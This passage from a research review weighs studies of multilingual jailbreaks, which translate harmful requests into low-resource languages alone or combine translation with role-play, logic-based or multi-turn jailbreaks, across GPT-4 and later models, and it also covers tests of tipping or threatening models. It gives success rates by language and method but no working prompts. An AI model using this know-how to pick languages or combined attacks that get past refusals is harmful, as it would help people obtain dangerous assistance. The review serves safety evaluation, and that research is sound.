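### Plain translation and translation with a jailbreak prompt

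*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did use human translations. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages, and a separate group of native speakers checked a sample. Deng and colleagues then tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4 at temperature 0. They translated the replies into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to label them safe, unsafe or invalid. In a pilot study, GPT-4's labels had agreed well with human evaluators' labels.

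They sent the translated requests both alone, as an ordinary speaker of the language might, and with a popular English role-play jailbreak in front. The table gives the share of unsafe responses. The last column gives the share of requests that got an unsafe response in at least one of the nine languages.

| Test | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Any of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
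| GPT-3.5, translation only | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% | 44.76% |
| GPT-4, translation only | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% | 27.30% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak prompt | 72.06% | 81.90% | 81.48% | 79.37% | 99.37% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak prompt | 28.25% | 40.21% | 37.14% | 44.76% | 79.05% |

Only the rows for translation alone are relevant to the claim that rare languages get past refusals. In those rows the unsafe rate rises as languages get rarer, but for GPT-3.5 the rise at the low-resource end depends on one language, Bengali, which had an unsafe rate of 28.25%. Swahili and Javanese averaged about 8%, below the medium-resource average. The pattern is more consistent for GPT-4, where all three low-resource languages had higher rates than any of the other six.

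With the jailbreak prompt, how rare the language was hardly mattered. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 44.44% in Italian and 43.49% in Swahili. Most of the effect came from the prompt, which worked on 28.25% of requests in English. Using another language added about 12 points on average. When Deng and colleagues also translated the jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model no longer fully understood the misleading instructions.

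The 79.05% for GPT-4 in the last row is close to Yong and colleagues' 79.04% only by coincidence, because the two figures describe different attacks. The first is for a jailbreak prompt combined with any of nine languages, including Chinese and Italian, and the second is for plain translation into any of four rare languages. The closest equivalent to the second attack in Deng and colleagues' data is plain translation into any of three low-resource languages, which succeeded on 22.86% of requests.

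That is far below 79%, but the two studies mostly agree. They tested the same version of GPT-4, and five of their languages overlap. For plain translation, Yong and colleagues found 13.27% in Bengali and 3.65% in Arabic, where Deng and colleagues found 12.70% and 3.49%. The English rates were 0.96% and 0.95%. The results differed most for Thai, at 10.38% and 5.08%. This is a good replication, given that the studies used different requests, translators and judges.

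Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the term "low-resource". Deng and colleagues applied it to languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. That makes Bengali low-resource, but Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource. Deng and colleagues also didn't test Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which got past refusals more often than any language they did test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) criticises this loose use of the term. In that study, one open-weight model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik, though both count as low-resource.

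The choice of requests also mattered. Deng and colleagues' pilot study used 15 requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, machine-translated into 30 languages. OpenAI had written these requests to be hard to refuse reliably. GPT-3.5's average unsafe rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. Both rates are much higher than those from the 315 requests, although the languages also differed.

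In *All Languages Matter* (2023), other researchers introduced a test of 14 safety scenarios in ten languages and also concluded that safety training needs to cover languages other than English.

### Harmful replies and irrelevant ones

A model that barely knows a language may fail to refuse and also fail to help. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two failures separately. They machine-translated harmful requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, sent them to GPT-4, and had GPT-4 label the replies as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. "Harmless" here meant that the model recognised the harm and declined. They then calculated

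harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies

GPT-4's harmful rate was between 0% and 2% in the high-resource languages and between 25% and 38% in the low-resource languages. Its following rate fell from at least 98% to between 65% and 82% in the low-resource languages, meaning it missed the point more often.

The harmful rate leaves irrelevant replies out of the denominator, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary ASR. For Igbo, the harmful rate was 38% and the following rate 72%, so about 27% of all replies were harmful. Across the nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged 30%, or about 22% of all replies. In their introduction, Shen and colleagues say that 35% of responses in low-resource languages contained harmful content, which matches neither average.

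The choice of denominator can also change which language looks most dangerous. Shen and colleagues' formula would raise Yong and colleagues' result from 53% to 76% for Zulu and from 29% to 86% for Hmong. The higher figures measure how rarely GPT-4 refused when it gave a clear response. The 86% figure greatly overstates an attacker's chance of getting help in Hmong, because two-thirds of the replies were useless.

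A language can also be so unfamiliar to a model that the attack becomes less effective. When Deng and colleagues gave plain translated requests to the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, its unsafe rate was 4.55% in medium-resource languages but 1.69% in low-resource ones, where a third of its replies were invalid. So even in 2023, at least one safety-trained model did not fit the rule that rarer languages work better.

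### The explanation from uneven safety training

Wei and colleagues proposed a general explanation a few months before the translation studies. A model acquires its abilities from a huge and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses a smaller and narrower set of examples. The model can therefore answer some inputs that are too unlike the safety examples to trigger a refusal. Wei and colleagues called this "mismatched generalization" and mentioned translation as one of many ways to exploit it. Yong and colleagues presented their result as an example of this.

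The system card attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports the premise. OpenAI wrote there that most of its alignment data was in English, and that nobody had robustly tested its safety measures in other languages. Most of the pretraining data was in English too. The explanation therefore works only if the small non-English part of the pretraining data was enough to teach GPT-4 some Zulu, but the non-English part of the alignment data was not enough to teach it to refuse in Zulu.

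The Zulu results fit this explanation. GPT-4 gave a clear response to 70% of the requests, so it evidently had some command of the language, but it refused only 17% of all requests. Other explanations also fit. The translation may have made the harm in a request less clear. Or GPT-4 may have understood enough Zulu to say something relevant but not enough to notice the harm, in which case the problem is poor language ability rather than a separate shortage of safety training. Yong and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works but not why, and that OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

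Bad translation probably didn't cause the unsafe answers, at least in the nine languages Deng and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5's average unsafe rate was 10.19% with human translations and 11.15% with machine translations. Nobody made the same comparison for Zulu or Hmong.

Shen and colleagues provided the most direct evidence by comparing Llama 2 before and after safety training. Before the training, the harmful rate was 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. In Meta's safety-trained version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap grew from 3 points to about 21, so safety training had helped much more in high-resource languages. One weakness is that the harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, and before safety training only about a quarter to a third of the model's replies were relevant.

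If the only problem were a shortage of safety examples in rare languages, adding some should fix it. The evidence on whether it does is conflicting. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 50 English examples, covering both unsafe and ordinary requests, and translate them into the nine languages. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate for plain translated requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95% after further training on the resulting 500 examples. They did not compare this with training on English examples alone, so some of the improvement may not have come from the added languages.

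Shen and colleagues had less success. They trained Llama 2 on safety examples translated into both common and rare languages, and the rate of harmful responses fell by 20 points in the common languages but by only about 10 in the rare ones. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, the rate went from 74% to 75% even though the training included Kamba examples. They concluded that the root cause was the lack of rare-language text in pretraining, which leaves the model knowing too little of these languages for later safety training to work well.

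This conclusion is plausible, and it would explain why GPT-3.5, which probably knew its nine languages better, responded so much more to the extra training. But the evidence for it is thin. When Shen and colleagues gave the same safety training to a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the rare and the common languages, so the gap between them did not shrink. Machine translation into Kamba may also have produced poor training examples.

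Safety training carries over between languages to some extent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training models on English examples to avoid toxic text also made their output less toxic in other languages. That study covered only high- and mid-resource languages because its toxicity-scoring tool did not support rarer ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises earlier behavioural evidence of such transfer for relying heavily on better-resourced languages and literal translations. A 2026 review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describes weaker safety behaviour in rare languages as a recurring finding.

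Later work on open-weight models has tried to separate failing to recognise harm from recognising it but failing to act. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They seldom refused harmless requests in either group of languages.

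Aziz and colleagues then looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They used high-resource languages to derive a score that is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The score also distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, including many in which the models rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially raised the score, the models refused many, but not all, of the harmful requests they had previously failed to refuse.

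So these models usually detected that a request in a rare language was harmful, but too weakly to refuse it. This fits the idea that refusals generalise less widely than language ability, and it counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which the model doesn't detect the harm at all. But in a larger model from one of the same families, Ivanova found that internal representations of harmful and harmless requests overlapped much more in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, so weak recognition may still be part of the problem in some languages. Neither study can settle what happened inside GPT-4 in 2023, because outsiders have never had access to its activations.

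## What later tests of rare languages found

The first published challenge to the 2023 finding concerned the content of GPT-4's answers and relied on a single example. Later researchers tested newer models and found that plain translation mostly doesn't get past refusals on the leading closed ones, at least in the languages they tried. Some smaller open-weight models still refuse less in rare languages, though it is much less clear how much harmful help they give.

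### One Scots Gaelic answer, read in full

Yong and colleagues had counted 43% of GPT-4's Scots Gaelic replies as bypasses, and they printed the opening of one as an example. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce that reply. They sent the same translated request to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0 and translated the reply with Google Translate, as in the original study. GPT-4's output can vary even at that setting, so they collected three replies.

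All three replies began by agreeing to help, much as the printed excerpt did. The rest was generic advice on planning a project and checking the result, with nothing useful about the dangerous part of the request. An older version of GPT-4 gave similar replies. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), an article by the same team, calls the attack "at best only partially successful".

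GPT-4's behaviour therefore reproduced fairly well, and the difference was that readers could now see the whole reply. A vague plan can meet Yong and colleagues' lenient definition of a bypass, so 43% may be accurate, even though the reproduction shows that a bypass could be worthless to the person asking.

Souly and colleagues checked one of the requests behind about 224 Scots Gaelic bypasses, which can't show how many of those bypasses would fail a stricter scoring rule. Getting three replies to the same request adds little. The example probably deserves more weight than a random one, because researchers tend to print striking cases, although they may also avoid printing anything dangerous. Scoring all 224 replies again under a stricter rule would give a proper estimate.

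Bowen and colleagues end their article by listing translation attacks among "empty jailbreaks", a far broader claim than one example can support. There is other evidence for it. Souly and colleagues included translation among the jailbreaks they scored, and its success rate on three small models was only 2.7% under Nguyen and colleagues' rubric judge. But this evidence doesn't show whether plain translation makes newer models give more harmful answers than English does.

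### The 2023 requests on newer models

Deng and colleagues released their 315 requests, in English and nine other languages, as a test set called MultiJail. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, ran it on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 request-response pairs. The unsafe rate was 22.2% in high-resource languages, which here include English, and 24.5% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The table gives the gap for each model, and a positive number means more unsafe answers in the low-resource languages.

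| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point. This holds for the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, but their own list shows a larger gap for Gemini 3 Pro. In 2023, GPT-4's gap on plain translated requests was about 7.2 points, with English added to Deng and colleagues' high-resource group to match the newer test. GPT-5.2's gap is −0.2 points.

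Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 account for the whole pooled gap. The other ten models have an average gap of about −0.2 points. Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5 are small models from 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as 2025–2026 releases. Small size and age therefore overlap in this sample, which makes it impossible to tell which of them matters. Neither is enough to produce a large gap, since Gemma 2 is also small and from 2024 but has a gap of only 0.7 points. Mistral Large 3 is large and recent and has a gap of 8.8 points.

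In this re-test, the sizes of the gaps are a better guide than the significance tests. Lee and colleagues report that the pooled gap of 2.3 points is not significant (p = 0.24). If all the pairs were independent, a gap of that size would be more than six standard errors. They aren't independent, because every model answered the same requests, but the p-value still seems to come from a much smaller sample than 81,900. Lee and colleagues also mark Qwen 3's gap of 1.5 points as significant but leave Llama 3.1's gap of 17.4 points unmarked, which is odd.

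Thirteen models, ten languages and 315 requests make 40,950 combinations, half of 81,900, so each model apparently answered each request twice in each language. Lee and colleagues don't say what differed between the two runs when they describe the re-test. Deng and colleagues had used MultiJail both with and without an English role-play jailbreak. If the re-test pooled the same two conditions, that would help explain why 22.2% of responses were unsafe even in high-resource languages, when GPT-4's rate for plain requests in 2023 was under 4%. It would also make the gaps between languages harder to interpret, because the jailbreak prompt flattened those gaps in 2023. A lenient judge or a few very compliant models could explain the high rate equally well.

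The choice of languages limits the result more, because MultiJail contains none of the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues used.

### Zulu, and a comparison with the wrong number

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested Zulu, along with Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans. They machine-translated the MultiJail requests, translated them back into English, and measured how much of the original wording and meaning survived. They kept only translations that scored at least one standard deviation above the average for their language on three measures, which left 47 requests. The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and all were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The researchers labelled the responses by hand.

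Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Across all models, language affected how often a reply was nonsense or off topic, but its effect on harmful answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With 47 requests, this is only weak evidence that language had no effect on harmful answers. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model, which suggests that a small gap remained between English and the other languages.

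Marx and Dunaiski present these low rates as a sharp change from 2023, citing a harmful response rate of 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for Swahili on GPT-3.5. That figure comes from tests that added a jailbreak prompt, which also worked on most English requests. Without that prompt, the Swahili rate was 7.94% on GPT-3.5 and 6.35% on GPT-4. The two GPT-3.5 figures are easy to confuse because they are in the same row of Deng and colleagues' detailed results.

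With the correct figure, the large drop in Swahili disappears. DeepSeek-V3's 13.0% is higher than GPT-3.5's 7.94%, although the difference is only about one standard error. Marx and Dunaiski's own data still support their conclusion that plain translation seldom works on these models, but the Swahili comparison doesn't show that it used to work and has stopped.

The Zulu results are better evidence of a change. Yong and colleagues found a bypass rate of 53% on GPT-4 in 2023, and Marx and Dunaiski found no more than 10% on GPT-4o. That difference is too large to be explained by sampling error on 47 requests. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies used different requests and scoring rules, and the newer one kept only the best translations. But the different requests are probably not the main reason for the drop, because the two 2023 studies of GPT-4 also used different requests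 and mostly agreed.

### Translation combined with another jailbreak

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested ten languages and found that plain translation also had little effect on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The results changed when the researchers combined translation with two published jailbreaks, a logic-based method and one from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The table gives the unsafe rates for six of the languages.

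| Model and attack | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, logic jailbreak | 61.0% | 61.5% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, Andriushchenko jailbreak | 15.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Sonnet 4, plain request | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
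| Sonnet 4, logic jailbreak | 6.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Sonnet 4, Andriushchenko jailbreak | 0.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |

For plain requests, Claude Sonnet 4 was as weak in English as in any other language. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was twice as high in Bengali as in English, but both rates were low. With the Andriushchenko jailbreak, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, and Sonnet 4's was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili. Changing the language can therefore still make an attack much more effective when the attacker also uses another technique.

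These results don't follow the rule that jailbreaks work better in rarer languages. Under the Andriushchenko jailbreak, Sonnet 4 was almost as vulnerable in Chinese as in Swahili, and much less vulnerable in Bengali. For GPT-4o the order was quite different, with jailbreaking far more effective in Bengali than in Chinese, and less effective in Turkish than in English. A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that developers had trained their models against the English version of a known jailbreak and this training carried over unevenly to other languages.

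Marx and Dunaiski combined translation with conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages. They replayed 55 conversations from an English collection, machine-translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant model in English, where 52.7% of the conversations produced harmful answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the least resistant at 83.6%. The average rate of harmful answers across the seven models was 72.7% in English, 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa.

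The conversations worked well, but less well when translated into a rare language. The comparison favored English, because the collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded as jailbreaks in English. That selection also makes the success rates higher than an attacker starting from scratch should expect. A headline that these models are vulnerable to conversations in low-resource languages would be true, but it would wrongly suggest that the languages caused the effect, which was stronger in English.

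### Smaller open-weight models

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in Lee and colleagues' re-test. Two other 2026 studies tested the same model, and their results for Yoruba, a Nigerian language, differ widely.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, took 100 requests from HarmBench, translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog with an open translation model, and had a small classifier label the responses as safe or unsafe. The paper leaves out 25 requests about copyrighted text. The tested model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a lower rate there would only have shown a lack of ability. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated requests (9.3%).

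Most of the unsafe answers came from 25 requests that include background text. Across the five languages, the model gave unsafe answers to 19.2% of those requests, compared with 4.4% of ordinary requests. In Yoruba, it gave an unsafe answer to one of the 50 ordinary requests, or 2%.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 AdvBench requests with Google Translate. They reported that plain translation had a success rate on this model of 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 97% in Zulu, compared with an average of about 8% in high-resource languages. Two other models of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, were also much weaker in some rarer languages, and the success rate in Swahili was about 95% on both.

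The two studies used different requests and translation tools, but their scoring rules probably explain most of the contrast. Ifebi and colleagues filtered responses for incoherence, then counted the rest as successes unless their judge classed them as refusals. The filter checked only whether a response was in the expected language or English, used valid characters and had at least 20 of them. A reply that repeated the request, or rambled in passable Yoruba about something else, would pass. The filter removed almost nothing, which they take as evidence that the models' output had not degraded. This evidence is weak because the filter did not test whether responses made sense.

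Gaikwad's rule has the opposite weakness, because it counts a garbled reply as safe and relies on a small classifier that may overlook harm in a language it handles badly. No Yoruba speaker checked the labels. The two results could both be accurate if Llama 3.1 8B almost never refuses in Yoruba but also almost never says anything harmful in it. Neither study measured the share of answers that are both harmful and useful, but for ordinary requests it is probably much nearer to 2% than to 100%, since the model writes Yoruba poorly.

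Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the drop. The comparable 2023 figure, however, is the 35% average for a single language. There may well have been progress, but comparing GPT-4 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can't show how much.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* did not use judges, on the grounds that they are unreliable for the languages it covers, which are Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in English, then measured how much of it appeared when the models read harmful requests in the African languages. In most cases it was under 10%. The main exception was Swahili on the Llama model, at about 27%.

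They also calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of stock refusal phrases. It averaged about 1%, and the paper concludes that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure misses any refusal in other words or in an unexpected language. It also can't distinguish harmful answers from garbled ones, since both give a low probability of a stock refusal. Garbling was common. Native speakers who read the outputs described repetition, copied prompts, switches into other languages and corrupted Amharic script. The researchers acknowledge that this may have lowered the scores.

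The study includes an example in which the Mistral model answered a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so the problem is not always poor language ability. The study is good evidence that the mechanism behind refusals in small models is weak in these languages, but it gives little indication of how often a user would get harmful help.

### How translation quality affects the results

A bad translation can lower or raise the measured success rate, depending on the scoring rule. It should lower the rate if success requires harmful content, because the garbled request no longer conveys what the user wants. But it may raise the rate if any non-refusal counts, because the request no longer looks like something to refuse.

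Ifebi and colleagues found evidence of the second effect. They translated some requests into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again, so that errors could build up. The success rate rose from 15% to 48% on Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, and from 14% to 51% on Aya Expanse in Korean. They suggest the changed phrasing makes harm harder to detect. Some of the extra successes may equally be replies to requests that were no longer harmful, and a count of non-refusals can't distinguish these from replies to harmful requests.

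Marx and Dunaiski argue for the first effect. In their multi-turn test, languages with better translations had higher success rates, with correlations of about 0.9. But they had only four translated languages, and those with the worst translations also had the least text online, so the correlation could reflect either bad translation or a model's poor command of the language.

They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

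| Language | Machine-translated conversations | Human testers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 |
| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 |
| Zulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 |
| Xhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but their English results suggest other causes. Human testers raised the success rate by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed, and by less in Zulu and Xhosa. The human testers could respond to what the model had just written, while the automated test sent a fixed script. The human testers also worked with only three of the seven models. Either difference could produce gains of this size without any improvement in translation. Better translation may also have helped, but this design can't isolate its effect.

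The most direct comparison is still from 2023, when Deng and colleagues found almost the same average unsafe rate for human and machine translations on GPT-3.5. Gaikwad partially checked this by keeping only the requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and the rates moved by at most 2.4 points. Both checks suggest that translation errors don't create the gap between languages, but neither covers Zulu, Hmong or Scots Gaelic, where machine translation is likely to be worse.

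Filtering out bad translations can also skew the results. Marx and Dunaiski discarded about 85% of the requests this way in their single-turn test. The requests that come through two passes of Google Translate intact are probably shorter and simpler than the rest, and a model may recognise them as harmful more easily, so a low success rate on them may not hold for the full set.

Language also affects the scoring. Lee and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels on English and Korean responses, and most judges agreed less with the human labels on the Korean ones. Korean has far more text available than Yoruba or Twi, so judges probably do even worse in those languages.

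### Where English is the weaker language

The main experiments in *ROK-FORTRESS* found a gap in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues wrote harmful requests using jailbreak tactics such as role-play, and had native speakers translate them into Korean. They scored 14 models on how much harmful content their answers contained, giving more weight to the most dangerous kinds. On requests that mentioned no particular country, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English, and the average drop was about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

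Part of this drop comes from the prompts themselves, which red-teamers had refined in English against mostly American models. Translation may have spoiled whatever made them work. To check, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics and sent only the plain requests. The five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. The five open-weight models from other countries and companies, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, complied more often in Korean, by an average of 6.0 points.

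Greater caution in Korean doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because some models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often as in English. Korean isn't a rare language either, so these results don't show what would happen in Zulu. Lee and colleagues cite another analysis, covering many model configurations, in which some frontier systems gave harmful answers more often in English than in lower-resource languages. That analysis attributes part of the reversal to weaker models' poor ability in those languages.

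The claim that "rare languages defeat safety training" is therefore wrong as a general rule for current models, though it was true of refusals by GPT-4 in 2023. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models of late 2025, translation alone into Bengali, Swahili or Javanese seems to give an attacker no advantage over English. Gemini 3 Pro may have a small gap between English and these languages. Among large open-weight models tested on the same requests, Mistral Large 3 has a clear gap, while DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 have none.

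The belief holds up best, in a limited form, for some open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters. These models refuse much less often in rare languages, but their harmful answers increase by less than their refusals fall. For Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers rose by 9 points in Gaikwad's test and 17 in Lee and colleagues' test, and both figures depend on automated judges.

None of these re-tests used Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani on a leading closed model, and the only closed models tested in Zulu are from 2024 and early 2025. To learn whether the original finding still holds, a researcher would need to start with those languages and have fluent speakers read the full answers.

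## Tips, threats and persuasion under controlled tests

Other folk beliefs hold that language models respond to social pressure much as people do. One is that a model will answer better if the user promises it a tip or threatens it. Another is that flattery, appeals to authority and similar tactics get past refusals. In controlled tests, tips and threats did not generally improve answers. Persuasion did get past refusals, but the effect was smaller than first reported.

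### Where the advice to tip or threaten came from

The advice to offer chatbots tips became popular through a joke about tipping ChatGPT, made in late 2023 by a programmer who posts on X as thebes. When someone asked whether a tip would help, she tested it. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reports that she asked for a short piece of code, added that she would not tip, or that she would tip $20 or $200 for a perfect solution, and averaged the length of five responses. According to Search Engine Journal, which called the test informal and unscientific, the responses were 2% shorter than usual when she said she would not tip, 6% longer when she offered $20 and 11% longer when she offered $200.

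If single responses typically vary in length by 20%, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of about 13%, so an 11% gain could easily be due to chance. Length is also a poor measure of quality. Windows Central called the test "a new study" and put "accurate" in its headline, although the test had measured only length. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), a research paper, cites the post as the reason for testing tips of $1 to $1,000.

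The broader idea that emotional appeals can improve a model's answers already had some academic support. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds an emotional sentence to a prompt, such as a statement that the task matters to the user's career. They wrote eleven of these sentences and tested them on 45 tasks with six models. None offered money or threatened violence. The paper reports relative improvements of 8% on a set of simpler tasks and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

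Both figures match the results for the best of the eleven sentences. With the original human-written prompts and no worked examples, the average score on the simpler tasks was 51.65. Adding one of the sentences raised it to 51.98 on average, and adding the best one raised it to 55.24. The 8% is the average gain from the best sentence across four versions of this test, while the average sentence improved scores by about 2%.

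The 115% is the average of two different gains. The best sentence raised the BIG-Bench score from 10.16 to 11.92 with human-written prompts, a gain of 17%, and from 2.39 to 7.47 with automatically generated prompts, a gain of 213%. On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert human performance, so the second percentage is large mainly because the starting score was close to guessing.

Picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing the scores will usually produce a gain even if none of them has any effect. Averaged across the sentences, GPT-4's score on the simpler tasks fell from 80.75 to 78.96, although it rose by 2 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. The best sentence on BIG-Bench also included instructions to explain the answer and give a confidence score, so its gain may have had little to do with emotion.

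Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and the answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher. This is more direct evidence that the emotional sentences can help, but each question had only one answer with an emotional prompt and one without, so all the raters judged the same 60 texts.

The best-known endorsement of threatening models came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in a live interview in May 2025 that all models "tend to do better if you threaten them", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He made the remark in passing, after the interviewer mentioned getting "sassy" with Google's Gemini, and he offered no data.

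### The Wharton test of tips and threats

In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the advice on 198 very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Each model answered every question 25 times with nothing added to the prompt, and 25 times with each of eight additions. These included tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, threats to punch the model or report it to HR, and EmotionPrompt's sentence about the user's career. Each model gave 4,950 answers to the science questions and 2,500 to the engineering questions for each version of the prompt.

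Testing eight additions on five models gives 40 comparisons with the plain prompt for each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results in 40, so some of these effects are probably real. But 14 of the 15 came from the two Gemini models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none.

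The clearest effects had little to do with the tips or threats themselves. One prompt addition imitated an email saying the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time. It sharply lowered the Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of the questions.

An elaborate story produced the largest gain, close to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. In the story, the model was an expert with a sick mother, it could earn a billion dollars, and its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work. Any part of the story could have contributed to the gain, including the hint to check the work.

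Meincke and colleagues conclude that threats and rewards "don't work". That is fair as advice, though the data do show scattered effects in particular models.

Later tests of tone have given similarly mixed results. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o got 84.8% of answers right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a gap of two questions on a 50-question test. When they ran the same questions again in February 2026, the rates were 82.6% and 82.2%. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite and rude prompts on three models and found few significant differences, which mostly faded when the subject areas were pooled.

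Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report the new run in a larger paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. The paper adds 570 questions from the MMLU knowledge test and a set of threats to destroy or kill the model.

| Model | No addition | Threat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | −2.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | −6.7 |
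| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | +1.3 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but for three of the models the tests treat ten runs of the same questions as the sample. Those tests therefore show that the effect is stable on these questions, but provide weaker evidence about its effect on others. Even so, a loss of 11 points is hard to reconcile with Brin's claim about "all models".

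### How a useless trick can seem to work

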